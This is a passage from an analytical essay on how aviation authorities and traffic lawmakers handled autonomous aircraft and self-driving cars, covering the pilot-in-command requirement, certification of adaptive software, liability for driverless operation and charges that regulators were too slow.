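None of these documents was a law, and the treaty behind them, the Chicago Convention of 1944, was more permissive than any of them. Article 8 allows an aircraft to fly without a pilot over a country only with that country's special authorisation. According to ICAO, the drafters meant without a pilot on board, so the article covers both remotely piloted and autonomous aircraft, and a state may authorise either. The article also requires states to ensure that pilotless aircraft are "so controlled as to obviate danger to civil aircraft". ICAO concluded that a remote pilot was essential near other traffic, but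 the article does not specify that a person must exercise this control.

ICAO deliberately narrowed its focus to remotely piloted aircraft. Its study group, set up in April 2007, decided in September 2009 that only these could fly alongside crewed aircraft outside reserved airspace, and ICAO dropped other unmanned aircraft from its programme. The circular still let states accommodate those aircraft through special provisions or in airspace closed to other traffic, but it did not count this as integration. A country could therefore let an autonomous aircraft survey an empty desert without any change to the international framework, but an airline could not plan a network of routes around such arrangements.

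The European task force came closest to a plan for reaching full autonomy. It recommended that authorities first gain experience certifying aircraft whose pilots could still monitor them and intervene. It expected autonomy to require special conditions, extra requirements that an authority writes for one unusual design. It also listed non-deterministic algorithms among the techniques developers would have to prove safe.

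Experience with a pilot in charge is weak evidence about flight without one unless somebody records what the pilot did. Suppose a fleet flies 100,000 hours with one accident, and its pilots step in 50 times. If all 50 interventions were necessary, the software alone would have failed about once in 2,000 hours. If only two were necessary, it would have failed about once in 33,000 hours, counting the accident. The accident record is the same in both cases. In its discussion of autonomy, the task force did not call for a record of what pilots did.

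The FAA used the strictest wording, "Autonomous operations are not permitted", but a footnote made the ban much narrower. It defined autonomous operations as those of any system designed so that nobody can affect the aircraft's normal operation. An aircraft that planned its own route, avoided traffic and chose where to land would not count as autonomous if a pilot on the ground could override it. The ban therefore did not itself prohibit software from making these decisions.

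The CAA used the word "autonomous" in two senses. Its glossary, like ICAO's, defines an autonomous aircraft as one that doesn't allow a pilot to intervene. In its chapter on autonomy, the CAA started instead from a dictionary definition, "freedom from external control or influence", and argued that every system must behave deterministically to meet airworthiness requirements. It concluded that no existing system was autonomous. The argument fails because whether software is deterministic is a separate question from whether a person is in control. A deterministic program can fly an aircraft with nobody watching.

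The same chapter says that no regulation specifically prohibits non-deterministic systems, but their developers would have to resolve several safety questions first. Learning systems might also be acceptable, though the airworthiness requirements could prevent operators from using them to their full potential. An applicant could therefore have proposed an adaptive controller to the CAA in 2015, but the aircraft would have needed a remote pilot in command, like every other unmanned aircraft.

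### When the pilot cannot help

Relying on a pilot left a gap, because a remote pilot depends on a radio link. If a fleet flies 3 million hours a year and loses the link once every 1,000 hours, the software has to fly without the pilot 3,000 times a year, possibly in bad weather or close to other aircraft.

The JAA/Eurocontrol task force expected unmanned aircraft to use fully autonomous functions after a total loss of the control link. It would let a manufacturer count emergency procedures, such as flying automatically to a safe landing or crash area, towards the safety target, as long as they did not become a "catch-all" for every failure. The FAA required override authority only during "normal" operations and listed loss of the link as a research topic.

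Even a working link may be too slow. Two aircraft flying head-on at 200 knots each close at about 206 metres per second. If the pilot needs five seconds to decide and the link adds one second in each direction, the distance between them shrinks by more than 1.4 kilometres before the avoiding turn begins. The CAA accepted that in such cases the aircraft might need systems with full authority to act by themselves.

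Requiring a pilot could make autonomous decisions rarer and simpler, and ensure that somebody was answerable for the flight, but authorities still had to certify those decisions. They needed evidence that the software would behave acceptably alone in some of the worst conditions it would meet.

### What became of the pilot requirement

The current edition of Britain's CAP 722, CAA (2024), keeps most of the old text. It repeats the argument about determinism almost word for word and still places every unmanned aircraft under a remote pilot. It also adds a scale of automation from 0 to 5. At Level 5 no human intervention is possible, which is hard to reconcile with a pilot in command. The scale seems to describe where the technology may be going, and the CAA hasn't yet changed the rule to match.

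In April 2024, ICAO's council adopted further standards for remotely piloted aircraft, including provisions for remote pilot licences, according to AIN's *International Skies Open Wider with ICAO's Latest Drone Regulations* (2024).

In Europe, EASA's *Concept of Operations* (2015) assumed almost throughout that drones had remote pilots, and it postponed full autonomy. The EU rules that followed in 2019 define an autonomous operation as one in which the remote pilot cannot intervene. They exclude such operations from the low-risk category that needs no permission, but operators may apply for authorisation case by case.

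The FAA has moved furthest from its 2013 position. Its rule for small drones, in force since August 2016, still requires a certificated remote pilot who can direct the aircraft. In August 2025 it proposed rules for routine drone flights beyond the operator's sight. The proposal would not require licensed pilots, but a flight coordinator would still oversee the largely automated flights and could be in charge of several aircraft at once.

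### Research without policy

While these documents kept a pilot in charge, several agencies paid for studies of what it would take to rely on the software. The National Research Council's *Autonomy Research for Civil Aviation* (2014), written at NASA's request, examined what it called "increasingly autonomous" systems. It covered aircraft and air traffic management, where the council thought the technical, social and legal challenges were greatest, and left out ground equipment such as snow ploughs.

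The council recommended eight research projects and marked four as the most urgent and difficult:

- how adaptive and non-deterministic systems behave
- how aircraft can operate without continuous human oversight
- modelling and simulation
- verification, validation and certification

Two of the four correspond closely to the two conditions the CAA treated as fixed: deterministic software and a human in command. The council asked for research on what would happen without those conditions. Its report advised NASA and others, and the FAA did not have to act on it.

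The studies by Bhattacharyya and colleagues for NASA and by Wilkinson and colleagues for the FAA examined similar questions in more detail, objective by objective. Neither changed what an applicant had to do. Reports of this kind written for the FAA carry a notice that they are not FAA policy.

The Pentagon's technology investment strategy of 2015, written by a working group on testing and verifying autonomous systems, set five goals:

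1. Better methods for writing and analysing requirements.
2. Designs that produce evidence of their own correctness as engineers build them.
3. Evidence that accumulates from research through development and operational testing.
4. Prediction of the system's behaviour at run time, and recovery when it goes wrong.
5. Structured arguments that the system is safe and effective.

These goals cover nearly the whole range of remedies researchers had proposed, and the licence framework by Tate and colleagues combined many of the same elements a year later. The strategy directed research money but did not set a standard for approval. This is more surprising than in the civil case, because the US armed forces approve their own aircraft and could have accepted a new method without consulting an outside regulator. They evidently did not think the methods were ready, which agrees with Tate and colleagues'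 conclusion about learning systems.

There is a reasonable case for paying for research first, because a regulator who writes a standard before anyone has used the method may commit the industry to the wrong method for decades. But manufacturers were also waiting. A company is unlikely to spend years developing an adaptive controller without knowing what evidence the authority will accept, and the authority is unlikely to decide without a real project to examine. The trial on a real system that Wilkinson and colleagues recommended could have given the authority such a project, though it would have cost far more than a desk study.

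Policy eventually followed, but mostly for a different kind of software. The FAA's roadmap for AI safety assurance, published in July 2024, separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. It favours starting with low-risk uses and working within the existing approval system. A joint committee of EUROCAE and SAE, an engineering standards body, has been working since 2019 on a development standard for aviation AI, known as ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. The committee limited the first issue to models that developers train beforehand and then freeze, and the document was still a draft in late 2025. The Pentagon's 2025 guidebook on developmental testing of autonomous systems more directly continues the Pentagon's earlier strategy.

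The first issue of ARP6983 covers only frozen models, so it will not address the adaptive systems that Wilkinson and colleagues studied in 2016. A manufacturer that wanted to put an adaptive flight controller in an airliner would get more specific help from their study than from the newer documents.

### Who counts as the driver

Lawmakers had to decide what to do with traffic laws that assume a driver. Nevada acted first, in June 2011, with a law that required its Department of Motor Vehicles to write rules for autonomous vehicles. The law also required a driving licence endorsement for people who operate these vehicles, and the endorsement had to recognise that an operator need not actively drive. The department tested Google's car under the resulting rules in 2012.

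Those rules kept a human responsible by defining the operator as the person who caused the vehicle to engage its autonomous mode, whether or not that person was in it. They also treated the operator as the driver for traffic offences. Someone who sent an empty car across town could therefore be responsible if it ran a red light at a junction they had never seen. The rule was clear for the police to apply, but it blamed a person who had little ability to prevent the offence.

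Google planned a car without a steering wheel or pedals and asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which sets US vehicle safety standards, how those standards would apply to it. Many of them refer to the driver, for example by requiring a warning light that the driver can see. In a letter dated 4 February 2016, the agency replied that if no occupant can drive the car, it is more reasonable to treat "whatever (as opposed to whoever) is doing the driving" as the driver, which in Google's design was the software.

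The agency's letter to Google was a limited breakthrough. The standard for brakes requires a foot control, which software cannot use. The agency said it could not solve that by interpretation, so Google would need an exemption or a change to the standard. The agency also left open how Google could show that its software met requirements written for a human driver. It did not assess how well the software drove, because it was only interpreting equipment standards, and manufacturers in the United States certify their own vehicles.

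Nevada needed someone to hold responsible for an offence, while the federal agency needed to know who, or what, had to receive a warning signal. Software can receive a signal but can't pay a fine, so their different answers could both be right. An aircraft's pilot in command is both the person held responsible and the one who receives warnings, which is one reason aviation authorities were reluctant to remove the pilot.

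Later laws have separated the roles of driver and occupant. Nevada allowed fully autonomous vehicles without a human operator on board in 2017, and in 2022 the federal vehicle-safety agency changed its crash-protection standards to fit vehicles without manual controls. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes an authorised company responsible for how a vehicle drives itself, and protects the person inside from prosecution for most driving offences while the vehicle is driving itself.

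The same work began more recently in aviation. The CAA and the Department for Transport asked for a legal review, which led to the Law Commission's *Aviation Autonomy* (2024), a consultation paper on drones and vertical take-off aircraft. It examines the duties the law gives to a pilot or remote pilot, and who should bear civil and criminal responsibility when a system performs them. A certifier can judge whether software flies safely without settling who is responsible, but an operator would find it hard to get insurance until that is settled.

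### Caution or delay?

Regulators partly accepted the criticism that they were too slow. JAA/Eurocontrol reported in 2004 that the lack of European rules was widely seen as a major obstacle to civil drones. In 2011, ICAO expected the civil market to stay limited until suitable rules existed.

Some of the delay had little to do with safety. EASA planned to base its drone policy directly on the 2004 report, and according to FlightGlobal, only the work of setting up the new agency had delayed the draft. An interim policy appeared in August 2009, more than five years after the report. In the United States, Congress set a September 2015 deadline for integrating civil drones into the national airspace. The FAA's first general rule for small commercial drones took effect eleven months after that deadline and was limited mainly to flights within the operator's sight.

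International work took longer still. According to the UN telecommunications agency (ITU, 2023), ICAO's first standards for the link between pilot and aircraft took effect in July 2021 and would become applicable by November 2026. The 2026 date is more than 19 years after ICAO set up its study group.

These delays affected aircraft that had a pilot, so it is hard to argue that autonomous aircraft would have arrived much sooner if authorities had dropped the pilot requirement. ICAO had narrowed its work to remotely piloted aircraft because it thought they could join other traffic in the medium term, and even they took two decades.

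Critics could fairly reply that requiring a pilot created some of the work. A person who must be able to take control needs a fast, secure link, with its own radio spectrum and performance standards. An autonomous aircraft would still have to communicate with air traffic control, but it could use a slower connection. The FAA's assumption of one pilot per aircraft also removed much of the commercial reason for autonomy. A company with 100 drones in the air would need 100 pilots, compared with ten if each could supervise ten aircraft. The CAA was more flexible about the number of aircraft per pilot, provided the applicant could show that the pilot would cope.

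Other obstacles would have remained under any rules. The task force listed expensive insurance, a shortage of secure radio frequencies and competition from crewed aircraft, which were sometimes cheaper. It also forecast, much too optimistically, that civil drones would be providing mobile communications from high altitude within six or seven years, or by 2011.

The safety evidence also favoured caution and gave authorities very little basis for approving full autonomy in airliners. In 2004 the task force noted that military drones, then the main source of experience, had not shown the reliability that civil authorities demanded of crewed aircraft. In 2011 ICAO reported that the technology to help a remote pilot avoid collisions outside controlled airspace was not yet in place. Adaptive control had given mixed results on the F-15, and the FAA's study listed verification methods that had yet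 to be developed.

The charge that regulators delayed is more convincing for questions they could have answered without new technology. Air Pilots, a British professional body, complained in its *UAV Working Group Report* (2016) that CAP 722 treated equivalence with crewed aircraft as sacrosanct but never defined the level of safety that would count as equivalent, and commented "issue ducked!" The 2024 edition of CAP 722 still calls for a way of avoiding collisions "at least equivalent" to a pilot looking out of the window, and its section on the subject gives no figure.

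A required detection rate for drones would have been hard to agree on, because pilots are not very good at spotting other aircraft by eye. But trials could have measured how often pilots succeed. If crews saw seven out of ten conflicting aircraft in time, a developer would have known that a drone had to detect at least 70 per cent of them, and a regulator who wanted more could have said how much more. Without a figure, a developer could spend years on a system and then learn that the authority had a higher standard in mind.

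Regulators could also have collected better data from the flights they allowed. The FAA wrote in 2013 that the availability and quality of safety data might determine how quickly drones could join other air traffic. At the time, it received safety reports only from operators with experimental certificates or special authorisations.
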